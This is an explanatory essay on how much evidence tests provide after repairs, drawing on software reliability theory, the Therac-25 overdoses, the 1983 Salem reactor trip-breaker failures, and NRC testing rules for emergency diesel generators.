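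The bound assumes that engineers correct each fault as soon as it causes a failure, that the correction does not affect other faults, and that the pattern of use stays the same. If a fault has to cause three failures before anyone can diagnose it, the bound triples. Bishop and Bloomfield checked the theory against an experiment with three versions of a program, which contained 31 distinct faults in total. Most of the times to failure were longer than the minimum implied by the bound.

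A bad repair can raise the bound on the failure rate considerably at first, but it hardly affects the bound in the long term. A fault introduced by a repair can add up to 1/(e × the time since the repair) to the expected failure rate. After 1,000 hours this is at most one failure in about 2,700 hours, but after a single hour it could be as high as one in about 2.7 hours. So even a theory that gives full credit for successful repairs provides almost no assurance just after a repair, when people have to decide whether to return the mechanism to service. *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 2002) later extended the theory to the chance of surviving a further period without a failure.

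Repeated repairs can also do more harm than good. *Looping Is Not Reliability* (2026), a study of AI agents that repeatedly revise code, shows when this happens. If a revision fixes a faulty program with probability α and breaks a correct one with probability β, another revision lowers the probability that the program is correct once that probability is above α/(α + β). This threshold is about 92% when α is 60% and β is 5%. In one observed case, an agent that had already fixed a fault received a failure report from the earlier version and reintroduced the fault in its next revision. A genuine new failure, by contrast, shows that the program is wrong and that a repair is worth attempting.

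### Confidence that the new version is no worse

An assessor can state how confident they are that a repair did no harm, instead of assuming that it changed nothing. Regulators already use informal versions of this idea. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a simplified approval process for medical devices that are substantially equivalent to one already on the market, and French railway law requires a changed system to be at least as safe overall as before.

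Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, calculated how much such a belief is worth. If the old system's PFD is p and the assessor has confidence c that the new one is no worse, the expected PFD of the new system before testing could be as high as

1 − (1 − p) × c

For an old PFD of 1 in 1,000 and 99% confidence, the result is about 1.1%, eleven times the old system's PFD. Nearly all of this comes from the remaining 1% of doubt, because the assessor has not ruled out a new version that fails every time. A few passed tests would rule out that case, but not a version that fails on one demand in fifty.

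Littlewood and colleagues show that an assessor who is certain the new system is better can still be too optimistic if they use what is known about the old system's PFD as the prior for the new one. Suppose an old program was equally likely to have a PFD of zero or 10%, and the changes would have reduced a PFD of 10% to 1%. The new program then passes 50 tests. Using the old probabilities, the assessor would calculate an expected PFD of about 0.05%, because a program with a PFD of 10% would hardly ever pass 50 tests. But the improvement made any remaining problem harder to detect. A program with a PFD of 1% passes 50 tests 61% of the time, so the correct expected PFD is about 0.38%.

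Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, study how much old evidence can count after a change, and criticize the usual choice between keeping all of it and discarding it. In their example, a self-driving car has driven without failure in autumn and winter and will now drive in the same city in spring and summer. The assessor is 90% confident that the car is at least as safe in the new season, and 80% confident for each season that it fails in no more than 1 in 10,000 traffic scenarios. Under these assumptions, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios can replace only about 120 summer ones in supporting a claim of fewer than 1 failure in 1,000 scenarios.

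The value of the old evidence also levels off. With 200 failure-free summer scenarios, the worst-case confidence is 84.4% with no winter evidence and 89.9% with a thousand winter scenarios, and more winter driving would add little. This example changes only the environment, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work. Old evidence might well count for less after a software repair, because weather records and traffic counts can support the claim that summer is easier, but often no comparable evidence shows that a repair did no harm.

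### The Therac-25

The accidents with the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine, show how dangerous it can be to trust a fix too readily. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reports that the machine gave massive overdoses to six patients between June 1985 and January 1987. Its maker, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had left out some of the hardware protection used in an earlier model and relied more on software. The FDA had required AECL only to notify it and show that the machine was substantially equivalent to one already on sale.

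A turntable moved different equipment into the beam's path for electron treatment, X-ray treatment, and positioning the patient with a light. Three small switches reported its position to the computer. In July 1985, at a clinic in Hamilton, Ontario, the machine kept shutting down and displaying that it had given no dose. The operator pressed the proceed key four times, which was standard practice. AECL later estimated that the patient received between 13,000 and 17,000 rads, compared with around 200 in a typical treatment.

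AECL's engineers could not reproduce the malfunction. They suspected that one of the switches had briefly failed, so they changed the hardware to tolerate a single faulty switch and added software checks on the turntable's movement. AECL then told hospitals that its analysis showed an improvement of "at least five orders of magnitude", a factor of 100,000. But it conceded in its final report to the FDA that it could only suspect the cause. The improvement could apply at most to the failure AECL suspected, and Leveson and Turner think a software error was the more likely cause.

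Yakima Valley Memorial Hospital in Washington State had the changes installed in early September 1985. In December its machine overdosed a patient and left a striped burn on her hip. The burn was evidence against the claim of five orders of magnitude, but the claim led the staff to dismiss it. The hospital's physicist later quoted the claim when he wrote that they had not believed in an overdose because AECL had added safety devices. AECL also told the hospital that the machine could not have caused the injury.

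By March 1986 a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, had treated more than 500 patients with its Therac-25 over two years without a serious accident. An operator there typed the code for X-rays by mistake and changed it to electrons within about eight seconds. The machine was still setting its magnets, and part of the software did not register the correction. The patient received a massive overdose. Two AECL engineers tested the machine for a day without reproducing the error message, and an outside firm found no electrical fault. The centre returned the machine to service on 7 April, and four days later it overdosed another patient in the same way. Both patients died from their injuries.

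The centre's physicist, Fritz Hager, and the operator then worked out that the fault appeared only when somebody edited the prescription quickly. Hager had to practise before he could produce it at will, and an AECL engineer could not reproduce it until Hager explained how fast to type. Tests at a slower pace, however many, would have given no evidence about this fault. The Therac-20, a sister machine, contained the same software error, but there it only blew fuses and tripped breakers, because independent circuits stopped the beam from turning on.

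In January 1987 a different fault caused a second overdose at Yakima. The software normally checked that the turntable was in position, but it skipped the check on every 256th pass through part of the program. If the operator pressed the "set" button at that moment, the beam could come on with the turntable in the wrong place. Someone pressing the button at random moments would have needed 766 attempts for a 95% chance of triggering the fault at least once. An FDA official thought this fault had probably caused the Hamilton accident too, but Leveson and Turner say there is no way to be sure.

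By then AECL had planned a wider set of changes in response to the Tyler accidents but had not yet installed them. The changes included a circuit to shut off the beam independently of the software, and one of the company's managers said they would have prevented the second Yakima overdose. The fault behind an accident may be only one of several, so broad protection can be more useful than a precise repair.

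In an internal FDA memo of February 1987, one of the agency's directors wrote that the planned changes could reasonably be expected to correct the Tyler fault, but that the agency could not say it was reasonably confident in the safety of the whole system. A reviewer also found that AECL's test results for the editing fix seemed to prove that it did not work. AECL explained that a technician had filled in the form incorrectly, and it had to repeat the test and send a corrected sheet.

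The final plan added independent hardware to check the turntable and to stop the beam after a single pulse that was too strong. FDA official Ed Miller later wrote that the agency could not be certain AECL had found every dangerous software fault, but was confident the added protection would prevent catastrophic results. The case for using the machine again therefore depended much less on the quality of the software repairs.

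## What did the 1983 Salem breaker failures show about which tests count?

Each of the Salem plant's two reactors had two trip breakers, which were large electrical switches wired in series, so opening either one made the control rods fall. In a closed breaker, a latch held the contacts together against strong springs that pushed them apart. Lifting a small trip bar released the latch and opened the breaker.

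Two devices on each breaker could lift the bar. In the undervoltage attachment, a powered electromagnet holds back a spring. The automatic protection system trips the reactor by cutting that power, which releases the spring to drive a lever against the bar. The shunt trip's magnet is normally off and lifts the bar when powered. It can be strong because it runs for only a moment. The undervoltage magnet runs for months at a time, and keeping it cool limits the attachment's force.

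In 1983 the automatic signal at Salem went only to the undervoltage attachments. The manual switches in the control room also operated a second, stronger device, which therefore worked only if a person used those switches.

### A success two days before the failure

*Salem Restart Evaluation* (Dircks, 1983), the NRC's report on whether the plant could run again, describes a Unit 2 breaker that failed a surveillance test in August 1982. Staff replaced the coil in its undervoltage attachment, tested the breaker and returned it to service. On 6 January 1983 the protection system signalled a trip on Unit 2, and one of the two breakers stayed closed. NRC's *LER No. 311/83-001 and 311/82-072*, a later risk analysis, treated the August failure as incidental to the January one. That makes sense for estimating the risk on a single day, but two failures on one reactor in five months were also evidence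 about the attachments in general.

The plant's owner blamed dirt and corrosion. According to the main part of Dircks's report, staff cleaned, lubricated and readjusted the attachment, along with those on all the Unit 1 breakers, under the supervision of a representative of Westinghouse, the manufacturer. But Franklin Research Center, a contractor whose findings Dircks appended, heard that the Westinghouse technician had recorded work on only one breaker, and with a different lubricant.

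On 20 February both Unit 1 breakers worked properly during reactor trips. Two days later, with Unit 1 at 20% power, part of the electrical supply failed and the water level in the steam generators fell. The protection system sent a trip signal, but neither breaker opened. Operators who had seen the falling levels tripped the reactor by hand about three seconds later, according to NRC's *LER No. 272/83-011 and -012*, a risk analysis of the February events. On 25 February, at 12% power, both breakers again failed to open on the automatic signal, and the operators took about 25 seconds to trip the reactor by hand. An NRC bulletin explained that the manual trips worked because they also operated the shunt devices.

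Nobody noticed the first double failure for four days. The rods had fallen, and the investigation concentrated on why the operators had needed to trip the reactor. The plant had no formal procedure for reviewing a trip, and its staff looked closely at the computer printout of the sequence of events only on 26 February, after the NRC asked questions.

A real demand tests a safety mechanism more realistically than any planned test. Both breakers failed on a real demand on 22 February, but nobody recognized the failure, and the plant restarted the reactor with the same attachments. NRC put the combined chance of core damage from the two events at about 4.6 in 1,000, assuming a 10% chance that operators would not trip the reactor by hand. Before restarting the reactor after the second event, the owner agreed that after every trip, a supervisor who understood the printouts would read them before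 the reactor could run again.

### Testing the wrong path

Before February, staff tripped each Unit 1 breaker about once a week with the shunt trip and once every two months with the undervoltage attachment. The two tests look the same because the breaker opens either way. But the undervoltage attachment does nothing in a shunt test, so no number of shunt tests could have revealed that it was sticking.

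The weekly tests still provided evidence about the parts that both devices use, such as the trip bar, the latch and the contacts. But Houston (1983), in *Proposed Scram Breaker Test Frequencies at Salem Unit 1*, attributed more than 70% of known trip breaker failures to the undervoltage mechanism, which Salem tested least often.

A trip that uses both devices at once has a different weakness, because it succeeds if either of them works.

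| How the breaker opens | Device used | What a success can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Shunt test | Shunt trip | A stuck undervoltage attachment |
| Undervoltage test | Undervoltage attachment | A dead shunt trip |
| Manual trip from the control room | Both | Failure of either one |
| Automatic trip in early 1983 | Undervoltage attachment | A dead shunt trip |
| Automatic trip after the NRC's changes | Both | Failure of either one |

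The last row reflects a change the NRC required after Salem. According to the NRC's *Issue 75*, plants with Westinghouse or Babcock & Wilcox reactors had to connect the automatic signal to the shunt trip as well. This made the breakers more likely to open, but it made an ordinary trip less informative, since a reactor could trip correctly for years with one device broken. The NRC therefore also required plants to test the two devices independently. At Salem, staff had to test the undervoltage attachments, the shunt trips and the manual switches separately in the 24 hours before each startup.

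A failure-free run of tests counts only for the parts those tests used. By February 1983, Salem had about six months of weekly shunt tests, but none of them counted as a test of the undervoltage attachments.

### Testing equipment as found

After the failure on 25 February, people operated the attachments by hand and lubricated them. The attachments then worked normally, and nobody could make them fail again. One failed device was not lubricated, but it was damaged before Franklin could inspect it.

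Westinghouse examined an attachment that the owner identified as the one from breaker B on Unit 1. The latch showed no excessive wear. Friction could still have caused the failure, but handling and lubricant would have removed the signs. The examiners also found a bent leaf spring, which they said normal operation could not have bent. If the spring had pressed hard enough on the latch, it could have stopped the attachment from releasing. But when Westinghouse received the attachment, it would not latch at all, and a breaker fitted with it would have been hard to close, so it is unclear whether the spring was in the same condition on 25 February.

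As-found testing is meant to prevent this loss of evidence. Staff test the equipment before anyone cleans, oils, adjusts or even operates it. They then do the maintenance and run an as-left test, which shows whether the equipment is fit to return to service. An estimate of how reliable the equipment was between services should use the as-found result, because it shows whether the equipment would have worked if it had been needed just before the maintenance.

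On 10 March, Franklin's staff mounted the attachment from Unit 2's breaker B on a breaker and released it by hand. The lever moved up to the trip bar, but the breaker did not trip. A second attempt also failed. The next two attempts and the electrical operations that followed all succeeded. If someone had worked the attachment twice before starting to count, the record would have shown no failures.

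The NRC warns against unacceptable preconditioning for this reason. A step taken before a test is a problem if it could fix the fault the test is supposed to find, even if nobody intends to cheat. If a crew always oils a latch before timing the breaker, every recorded test is of a freshly oiled latch, but the latch may have gone six months without oil when it has to work in an emergency. Connecting a recorder before the test is harmless because it doesn't change the latch.

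Salem's new maintenance routine sensibly put testing before servicing. Every six months, staff would time each breaker three times, measure the forces in it and check the voltage at which the undervoltage attachment released. They would then service and lubricate the breaker and repeat all the measurements. If a result was outside its limits, they had to tell the NRC before correcting anything, which would also give investigators a chance to see the fault. The NRC lists a related task for itself, writing instructions for preserving evidence after an incident.

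### What the restart tests proved

Salem's owner fitted new undervoltage attachments to Unit 1's two main breakers and the two bypass breakers that replace them during tests. Westinghouse had already tripped each attachment 25 times on a test breaker. After installation, staff tripped each one ten more times, 30 minutes apart, and then timed the breaker's response to a signal from the protection system. There were no failures, as the procedure required.

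An earlier, more lenient plan called for runs of 10, 40 and then 50 trips, depending on how many failures occurred. By Franklin's reading, it could have accepted two failures in 100 trips. The owner's document called the plan statistically sound. Franklin replied that if each breaker had a 2% probability of failure on demand, both would fail together once in 2,500 trips even if their failures were independent, or once in 50 years at Salem's rate of about 50 trips a year. If the two always failed together, it would happen about once a year.

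Going by the counts alone, though, 100 tests with two failures are slightly better evidence of reliability than 35 tests with none. The upper bound on the failure rate, at 95% confidence, is 6.2% for the first and 8.2% for the second. Franklin's position is still more sensible, because a new attachment should not fail at all in its first hundred trips. A failure would suggest a fault in that particular device, and engineers ought to find the cause before anyone relied on it.

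By the zero-failure formula, the ten tests at the plant alone support 95% confidence only that an attachment's PFD is below 26%. Adding the 25 tests at Westinghouse lowers the bound to 8.2%, provided that transport and installation changed nothing. Pooling all four attachments gives 140 passes and a bound of 2.1%, but this assumes that the four are alike, and Franklin found manufacturing differences among them.

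A reactor trip system needs to be far more reliable than this. Houston used a goal of no more than 3 failures in 100,000 demands. Demonstrating that directly, at 95% confidence, would take almost 100,000 tests without a failure. If the two breakers failed independently, each would need a PFD of about 0.55%, which 546 tests without a failure could support. With a PFD of 8.2% for each breaker, both would fail on about 0.67% of demands even if they were independent, more than 200 times the goal. Two double failures in four days had made that independence hard to believe.

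Houston also calculated how often staff would have to test the breakers to meet the goal. A hidden fault lasts until the next test or demand, so on average it goes unnoticed for about half the interval between tests. If the pair of breakers behaves as a single unit that fails λ times a year, and tests are t years apart, the system is unavailable for a fraction λt/2 of the time. For two independent breakers that each fail λ times a year, the fraction is λ²t²/3.

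Westinghouse reactors had suffered one double failure in 250 reactor-years, if Salem's two events are counted as one. The first formula then requires a test about every six days, or more often than every three days if the events are counted separately. The second formula uses 21 failures of individual breakers in 220 reactor-years and requires a test every 35 days. The owner had proposed testing the undervoltage attachments every 31 days, which is enough only if the breakers are independent. Houston warned that both models might be grossly oversimplified, and supported monthly testing partly on engineering judgement.

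### What else supported the restart

The case for restarting depended heavily on explaining why the old attachments had failed, and people disagreed about the details. The owner blamed a lack of proper lubrication. Westinghouse blamed maintenance more broadly and ruled out its own design and manufacturing. Franklin thought dust, wear, poor lubrication, frequent operation and nicks in the latch had all contributed, with no single main cause. The NRC settled on excessive wear, made worse by poor lubrication and maintenance, and considered the cause "sufficiently identified for restart".

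Reports from other sites fit a maintenance problem better than a defect in every attachment. According to the NRC's *Closeout of IE Bulletin 83-01*, the agency had sent 50 facilities a bulletin requiring action, and attachment malfunctions came to light at only two sites besides Salem. A design weakness could still have made the attachments unusually sensitive to neglect.

Most of the suspected causes take years to develop. Nobody seems to have lubricated the old attachments between their manufacture in about 1972 and January 1983. Franklin estimated that the attachment it examined had tripped 400 to 500 times, and its latch surfaces were rough. Westinghouse started smoothing these surfaces by hand in 1973, and the new attachments included that change.

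New parts therefore made the short run of tests more useful than the statistical bound suggests. In the first months, before much wear, the main worry was a defective part or a mistake in fitting it, and such faults often show up quickly. An attachment that failed half the time because of bad fitting would have only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing ten tests. The case for trusting the attachment was weaker over the longer term. Franklin saw too little evidence that current manufacturing and maintenance would prevent failures from age, and considered the attachment much less reliable than the breaker it was mounted on.

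#### Measuring the margin

A trip test has only two outcomes, so an attachment with barely enough force passes just as a strong one does. The NRC therefore required each attachment to produce at least twice the force needed to lift its breaker's trip bar. In Westinghouse's examination, the attachment from breaker B tripped the test breaker normally with a load of 1.5 or 2.3 pounds on the trip bar, but became erratic at 3.3 pounds. A properly maintained breaker should need at most 31 ounces, or about 1.9 pounds, so the measurements showed that the attachment had some force to spare. But Westinghouse took them after the lubrication, so they are weak evidence of the attachment's condition on 25 February.

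Measurements can also replace many trips. Suppose ten force readings come from a bell curve, and their average is four standard deviations above the force required. Standard statistical tables then give 95% confidence that less than 1% of operations fall short. Showing the same thing with trips alone would take 299 without a failure. The calculation depends on the forces actually following a bell curve. A latch that occasionally jams produces no force when it does, and ten good readings are weak evidence of how often that happens.

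Jamming was a real possibility at Salem. Franklin identified two ways the attachment could fail. The latch could bind, so that the lever never moved, or the lever could move with too little force to lift a stiff trip bar. Force measurements are good for detecting a weak lever. To look for a binding latch, staff can slowly lower the voltage on the magnet and note when the attachment lets go. The one Franklin examined should have let go between 30% and 60% of normal voltage, but it held on until 26%, and its arm moved partway and hesitated a few volts before that. It could still have passed an ordinary trip test, which cuts the voltage to zero at once. After Franklin reset a badly adjusted spring, the attachment let go at 54%.

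Salem's force measurements looked reassuring. The new attachments struck with at least 3.3 pounds of force, and sharp pushes of about one pound or less were enough to trip the breakers. But the testers pushed by hand, and Franklin could not tell whether those pushes resembled the blow from an attachment. The testers also measured the steady pull needed to lift each trip bar. According to Franklin's report of a visit on 31 March, only one of the four breakers met the 31-ounce limit. A week later the owner wrote that all four did, and the NRC accepted this. Dircks does not explain the difference.

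#### Protection that did not depend on the attachments

The operators also served as a backup, with new instructions to trip the reactor by hand whenever the control room showed an automatic trip demand, without first assessing the plant. A manual trip would activate the shunt trips even if both undervoltage attachments stuck. NRC staff walked through the steps in the control room and found that an operator could complete them in less than half a minute. In the most severe case the staff considered, a loss of the water supply to the steam generators, pressure would stay within design limits even without a reactor trip if the operators shut off the turbine within about a minute and a half.

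### Faults that come and go

The Unit 1 breakers had an intermittent fault, working on 20 February and failing on the 22nd. Testing such a breaker many times in one day can be misleading, because each operation may free the latch for the next.

Suppose a latch sticks 30% of the time after a week without moving, but never within an hour of its last movement. Ten tests at 30-minute intervals take four and a half hours. Only the first follows a week without moving, so the latch has a 70% chance of passing all ten. If the tests are a week apart, its chance of passing them all is about 3%, but the series takes nine weeks.

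The 30-minute interval at Salem was a compromise. A draft of the restart report, filed with Houston's memo, included a request for pauses in the planned endurance tests long enough for the equipment to return to steady conditions. The NRC probably wanted the interval between the ten installation tests for the same reason. The undervoltage magnet normally stays on and gets warm, so tripping it repeatedly without a pause would test it in an unusual state. Half an hour may be long enough for the magnet to warm up again, but far too short for dust to collect or a lubricant to dry out.

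The test environment matters too. When Franklin's investigator visited Salem, an inverter about four feet from the breakers was blowing hot air into their compartments. A test on a cool workbench would miss any effect of that heat, so the draft report recommended endurance tests under conditions like those in the plant.

The monthly undervoltage tests after the restart could supply some of the evidence that the short run lacked. Twelve passes in a year give an upper bound of only 22% on one breaker's failure probability. But each test can follow weeks of ordinary service, if nobody operates or oils the latch beforehand. For a latch that sticks after standing still, one such pass may be better evidence than nine consecutive passes in one afternoon. The plant relies on the breaker while these results accumulate, though, so it needs other protection in the meantime.

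### Why the NRC dropped the life tests

None of these tests could show how long a new attachment would last. The NRC therefore also wanted an endurance programme, with a detailed justification if the owner proposed fewer than 2,000 cycles. That number corresponds to 40 years of use at 50 trips a year, and would take about six weeks to run at one cycle every 30 minutes. The owner expected to finish the programme by October 1983, months after the restart, and planned to use the results to decide when to replace breakers or their parts.

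If an attachment completed 2,000 cycles without a failure, the zero-failure formula would give an upper bound of 0.15% on the PFD, but only if wear did not raise the PFD during the test. Rapid cycling also leaves out the effects of long periods at rest. Westinghouse reported that in 1972, after failures at another plant, it had operated a modified attachment more than 6,000 times without a malfunction. That was evidence about wear from repeated use, but not about the effects of a decade in service without lubrication.

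In July 1983 the NRC asked US reactor owners to run life tests on their trip breakers and to periodically replace breakers or parts based on the results. When it dropped both requests in October 1992, nobody had run life tests on General Electric breakers, and Westinghouse breakers had received only limited ones. The NRC had not accepted this level of testing as adequate, but the owners argued that their maintenance and regular testing made further life tests unnecessary.

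The NRC was persuaded by the operating record. Its *Required Actions Based on Generic Implications of Salem ATWS Events* (1992) describes a review of reports from 1986 to early 1991. In most of the reported problems, either a breaker would not close, which does not prevent a reactor from tripping, or staff found deterioration during planned maintenance, testing and inspection. Three breakers had opened slowly. In several cases, either the undervoltage attachment or the shunt trip had performed badly while the other device still worked. The review found only one breaker that stayed closed because both devices had failed. After the review, another breaker failed to open fully during a routine test.

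The NRC concluded that the automatic shunt trip and better maintenance and testing had made the breakers more reliable. A separate federal rule had also reduced the danger from a reactor that fails to trip. Because two devices now responded to every automatic signal, a breaker could still open when its undervoltage attachment was worn, and testing each device separately could reveal the worn one while the other still provided protection. Knowing exactly when an attachment would wear out had therefore become less important.

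The decision was reasonable, though the record has limits. The NRC counted failures without giving the number of demands, so its figures can't be used to calculate a probability of failure on demand. About five years of reports also provide little evidence about breakers near the end of their lives. The NRC concluded that further action on that question was no longer justified, but did not claim to have settled it. Plants that had promised to replace breakers or parts on a schedule could now revise those plans to reflect their own operating experience.

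## Does testing more often after failures make a backup generator more reliable?

An emergency diesel generator powers a nuclear plant's safety equipment when the outside grid fails. Most of its load is large electric motors, including those on the pumps that cool the core. A typical plant has two to four generators and needs only one. If the grid and all the generators fail together, the plant is in a station blackout, which can lead to a core melt.

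In the 1970s, backup generators at nuclear plants started on only about 94% of demands, according to *Item B-56*, the NRC's history of the problem. The goal for new plants was 99%. The agency estimated that raising a poor generator's starting reliability from 90% to 97% would cut a reactor's yearly chance of a core melt by 4 to 8 in 100,000, depending on the reactor type. The agency therefore had good reason to track each generator's failures.

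From the late 1970s, the NRC's remedy for a generator with a bad record was to test it more often. Frequent tests reveal the next fault sooner, and a series of passes may show that a repair worked, but testing can't improve the engine itself. Each test also causes some wear and may take the generator out of service for a while. In 1994, the NRC let plants stop the extra testing.

### Shorter intervals and gentler starts

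Regulatory Guide 1.108, which the NRC issued in 1976 and revised in 1977, based the interval between a generator's tests on its recent failures. Under the schedule that many plants later followed, staff counted the failures in a generator's last 20 and last 100 valid tests. Checking the 99% reliability goal directly was impractical because the 299 passes needed would take about 25 years at one test a month.

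In 1982 NRC staff proposed a less demanding scheme. A generator that started on less than 95% of demands would need an improvement programme, and one below 90% would also have to requalify through tests meant to show it was back at 95%. The staff also wanted to let plants keep a generator out of service for more than the usual 72 hours, within a yearly limit, if they needed the time to fix the problem.

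By then there was concern that the tests were damaging the engines. The standard specifications required staff to start a generator from cold, without oiling it first, and bring it to full speed within about ten seconds. In Generic Letter 84-15, *Proposed Staff Actions to Improve and Maintain Diesel Generator Reliability* (1984), the NRC said that these cold fast starts wore engines out prematurely and asked plants what they were doing to reduce them. Under its suggested specification, plants would do one cold fast start every 184 days and could oil and warm the engine before other tests. The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards had raised the same concern, and Sweden's regulator had already cut back on fast starts.

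The NRC could not drop fast starts altogether because plants' safety analyses assumed that a large pipe might break just as the grid failed, and the generators would then have to be ready within seconds. Later calculations for two typical plants suggested that 45 seconds, or even 118, would be soon enough.

A gentle start is a less realistic test. It doesn't show that a cold engine will reach full speed in ten seconds, and oiling the engine first could hide a fault, as oiling the latch could have at Salem. The NRC judged this loss of realism acceptable. Beckjord (1989), in *CRGR Review of Proposed Resolution of Generic Safety Issue B-56*, put forward a draft guide that cited a risk analysis, which found that running fast-start tests every six months instead of every month did not appreciably increase the risk of a core melt. Some plants also keep warm oil circulating whenever a generator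 is on standby. Testing the engine in that state is realistic because it would be in the same state at the start of a real emergency.

### The seven-test rule

The NRC's 1992 standard specifications for Westinghouse plants contained a simpler schedule. *Affected Technical Specification Pages* (1994), a filing for the Comanche Peak plant in Texas, reproduces it:

- A generator with three or fewer failures in its last 25 valid tests has a test every 31 days.
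- A generator with four or more has a test at least every 7 days, but no more than once every 24 hours.
- The shorter interval lasts until the generator has completed seven consecutive starts from standby, each with a load-and-run test, without a failure.

Monthly testing could then resume. If the generator later failed again and had four or more failures in its last 25 tests, it went back to the shorter interval until it had passed another seven tests in a row.

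The definition of a valid test affected the count. Beckjord's draft defined a load-and-run test as carrying the full emergency load, or close to the generator's continuous rating, for at least an hour. Staff could exclude a failure if it definitely came from equipment not used in an emergency, or from an operating error that someone could correct within a few minutes.

### What seven passes show

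The draft said that the seven tests were to demonstrate "the effectiveness of corrective actions taken and recovery of reliability levels". The tests can provide useful evidence that a repair worked, but very little evidence of how reliable the generator is. After seven passes, the upper confidence bound on the probability of failure on demand (PFD) is about 35%, and a generator with a PFD of 5% has a 70% chance of passing all seven.

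Beckjord's draft also required 14 passes after a major overhaul and 25 for a newly installed generator. Neither number is enough to show 95% reliability at 95% confidence.

| Purpose of the tests | Passes in a row | Upper bound on PFD (95% confidence) | Chance that a generator with a PFD of 5% passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to monthly testing | 7 | 35% | 70% |
| Return to service after a major overhaul | 14 | 19% | 49% |
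| Put a new generator into service | 25 | 11% | 28% |
| Show 95% reliability | 59 | 5% | 5% |

The 14 tests after an overhaul started a new record, as if the generator were new, whereas the old failures still counted after a smaller repair.

They should count, because four failures in 25 tests are strong evidence of a poor generator. Beckjord put reliability across the industry at 98%. A generator at that level has about a 1 in 700 chance of failing four or more times in 25 tests, compared with 3% for one with a PFD of 5% and 77% for one with a PFD of 20%. So the rule worked fairly well for identifying generators that needed attention, but much less well for showing when they had recovered. If the repair changed nothing, seven passes would bring the record to four failures in 32 tests, and the best estimate of the PFD would still be about 12%.

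The seven tests are most convincing when engineers know what went wrong and the fault caused frequent failures. A generator that still failed half the time would have less than a 1% chance of passing all seven. If the four failures had four different causes, seven passes would be little help in predicting a fifth.

The 1992 schedule also set no limit on the number of attempts. A generator that fails 20% of its tests will take 19 tests on average to pass seven in a row, which is less than three weeks at one test a day. Littlewood and Wright found the same weakness in repeating a software test until the program passes. Beckjord's draft guarded against this by requiring the plant to declare the generator inoperable and consider a major overhaul if a further failure during the extra tests brought the total to five or more in the last 25.

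Plants could also choose the interval between tests. Seven daily tests take a week, while seven weekly tests take a month and a half. The longer series is much better evidence about a fault that needs time to develop, as with the sticking latches at Salem.

Neither schedule would reveal a fault that appears only after a long run. In *Emergency Diesel Generator Power System Reliability 1987–1993*, Grant, Poloski and colleagues (1996) examined failures in the tests that plants run about every 18 months, which include a long endurance run. Many loose or leaking parts showed up only after the generator had run for more than an hour. The monthly test is usually too short to find them, and so were the tests in the seven-test rule.

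Weekly testing could still help while it lasted, by cutting the average time a new fault stayed hidden from about two weeks to three and a half days. It also builds up evidence faster, since 59 tests take a little over a year at one a week and almost five years at one a month. But these benefits depend on continuing to test weekly, and the rule ended the extra tests after seven passes.

### How testing can make a generator less reliable

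In December 1992 NRC staff published NUREG-1366, a review of surveillance testing that *Affected Technical Specification Pages* reprints in part. They concluded that plants tested their generators too often and that this was bad for safety.

Their broadest evidence was an industry study of 585 failures in 136 generators between January 1979 and early 1983. The study attributed 70 of the failures, or 12%, to surveillance testing, and turbochargers were among the parts most affected. That is enough to matter, but the other 88% had other causes. The failures also predate the 1984 letter on cold starts, and the staff hoped things had improved since.

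The staff found that loading the generators quickly did more harm than starting them quickly. They wrote that a fast start does little harm once an engine has oil in its moving parts, but going from no load to full load within two minutes can wear the piston rings and cylinder liners up to 40 times faster than normal. Manufacturers recommended taking half an hour or more. Plants still need to test fast loading occasionally, because in a real emergency the generator has to take up its load in about a minute. The staff recommended doing this only in the tests that simulate a loss of outside power at each refuelling. A plant could then run seven extra tests with gradual loading and avoid most of the wear.

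#### Time out of service

Frequent testing can also reduce the time equipment is available. At the Vermont Yankee plant, when one piece of safety equipment was out of order, staff had to test several others every day until it was working again. The plant's owner compared the benefit of finding hidden faults sooner with the time lost to the tests and resulting repairs. Daily testing made the core spray system, which cools the reactor in an emergency, unavailable at least four times as much as monthly testing did, and the diesel generators about three times as much.

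If each test makes a generator unavailable for one hour, monthly testing takes it out of service about 0.1% of the time and daily testing about 4%. This downtime is shorter if the generator can switch automatically from test mode to emergency mode, a feature Beckjord's draft recommended for new designs.

The owner wanted the NRC to remove the requirement. NRC staff cited the calculation while they were still reviewing it, though they said an earlier report had reached similar conclusions. The calculation also concerned daily tests of equipment with no known fault. Weekly tests of a generator that has failed four times take less time and are more likely to find a problem, so the factors of three and four overstate the harm from the seven-test rule.

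The staff recommended ending the daily tests of unrelated equipment. If a generator itself failed, plants would test the others once, within eight hours, unless they could rule out a shared cause.

#### Harm from inspections

Taking an engine apart to check it can also cause faults. In August 1983 a crankshaft broke in a Transamerica Delaval generator at the Shoreham plant in New York State, and investigators later found many defects in the company's engines. Plants that owned these engines reviewed the design and manufacture of the important parts and did extra tests and inspections. The NRC then made periodic inspections a condition of the plants' licences, some of which required dismantling the engine.

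In March 1994 the NRC agreed to remove those conditions. Most of the inspections had found little or no wear, and each one risked introducing dirt or a reassembly error. From 1990 to 1992 the median reliability of these generators was 99.1%, about one percentage point above the industry average. The inspections were still compulsory then, so this record doesn't prove that the engines would have done as well without them. But years of operation, on top of a thorough design review, had given good evidence that the original defects were gone.

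### Why the NRC dropped accelerated testing

The nuclear industry had objected to the seven tests from the start. In 1989 its representative body, the Nuclear Management and Resources Council (NUMARC), argued that a plant should consider them only when the combined record of all its generators was poor. A combined record contains more data, so bad luck is less likely to distort it, but it can also hide one bad machine. If one generator has a PFD of 1% and another 10%, their average is 5.5%, only slightly worse than the 5% allowed by a 95% reliability target.

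The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards was concerned instead about "trigger values", the numbers of failures that would set off a response. NRC's *Removal of Accelerated Testing and Special Reporting Requirements for Emergency Diesel Generators* (1994), or Generic Letter 94-01, does not give the committee's reasoning, but such triggers can flag a reliable generator and miss an unreliable one. In Beckjord's draft, three failures in a generator's last 20 demands set off the strongest alert. A generator that just met the 95% target would have about an 8% chance of setting off that alert in 20 demands, while one with a PFD of 10% would have a 68% chance of avoiding it. The draft acknowledged that estimates from so few demands are uncertain.

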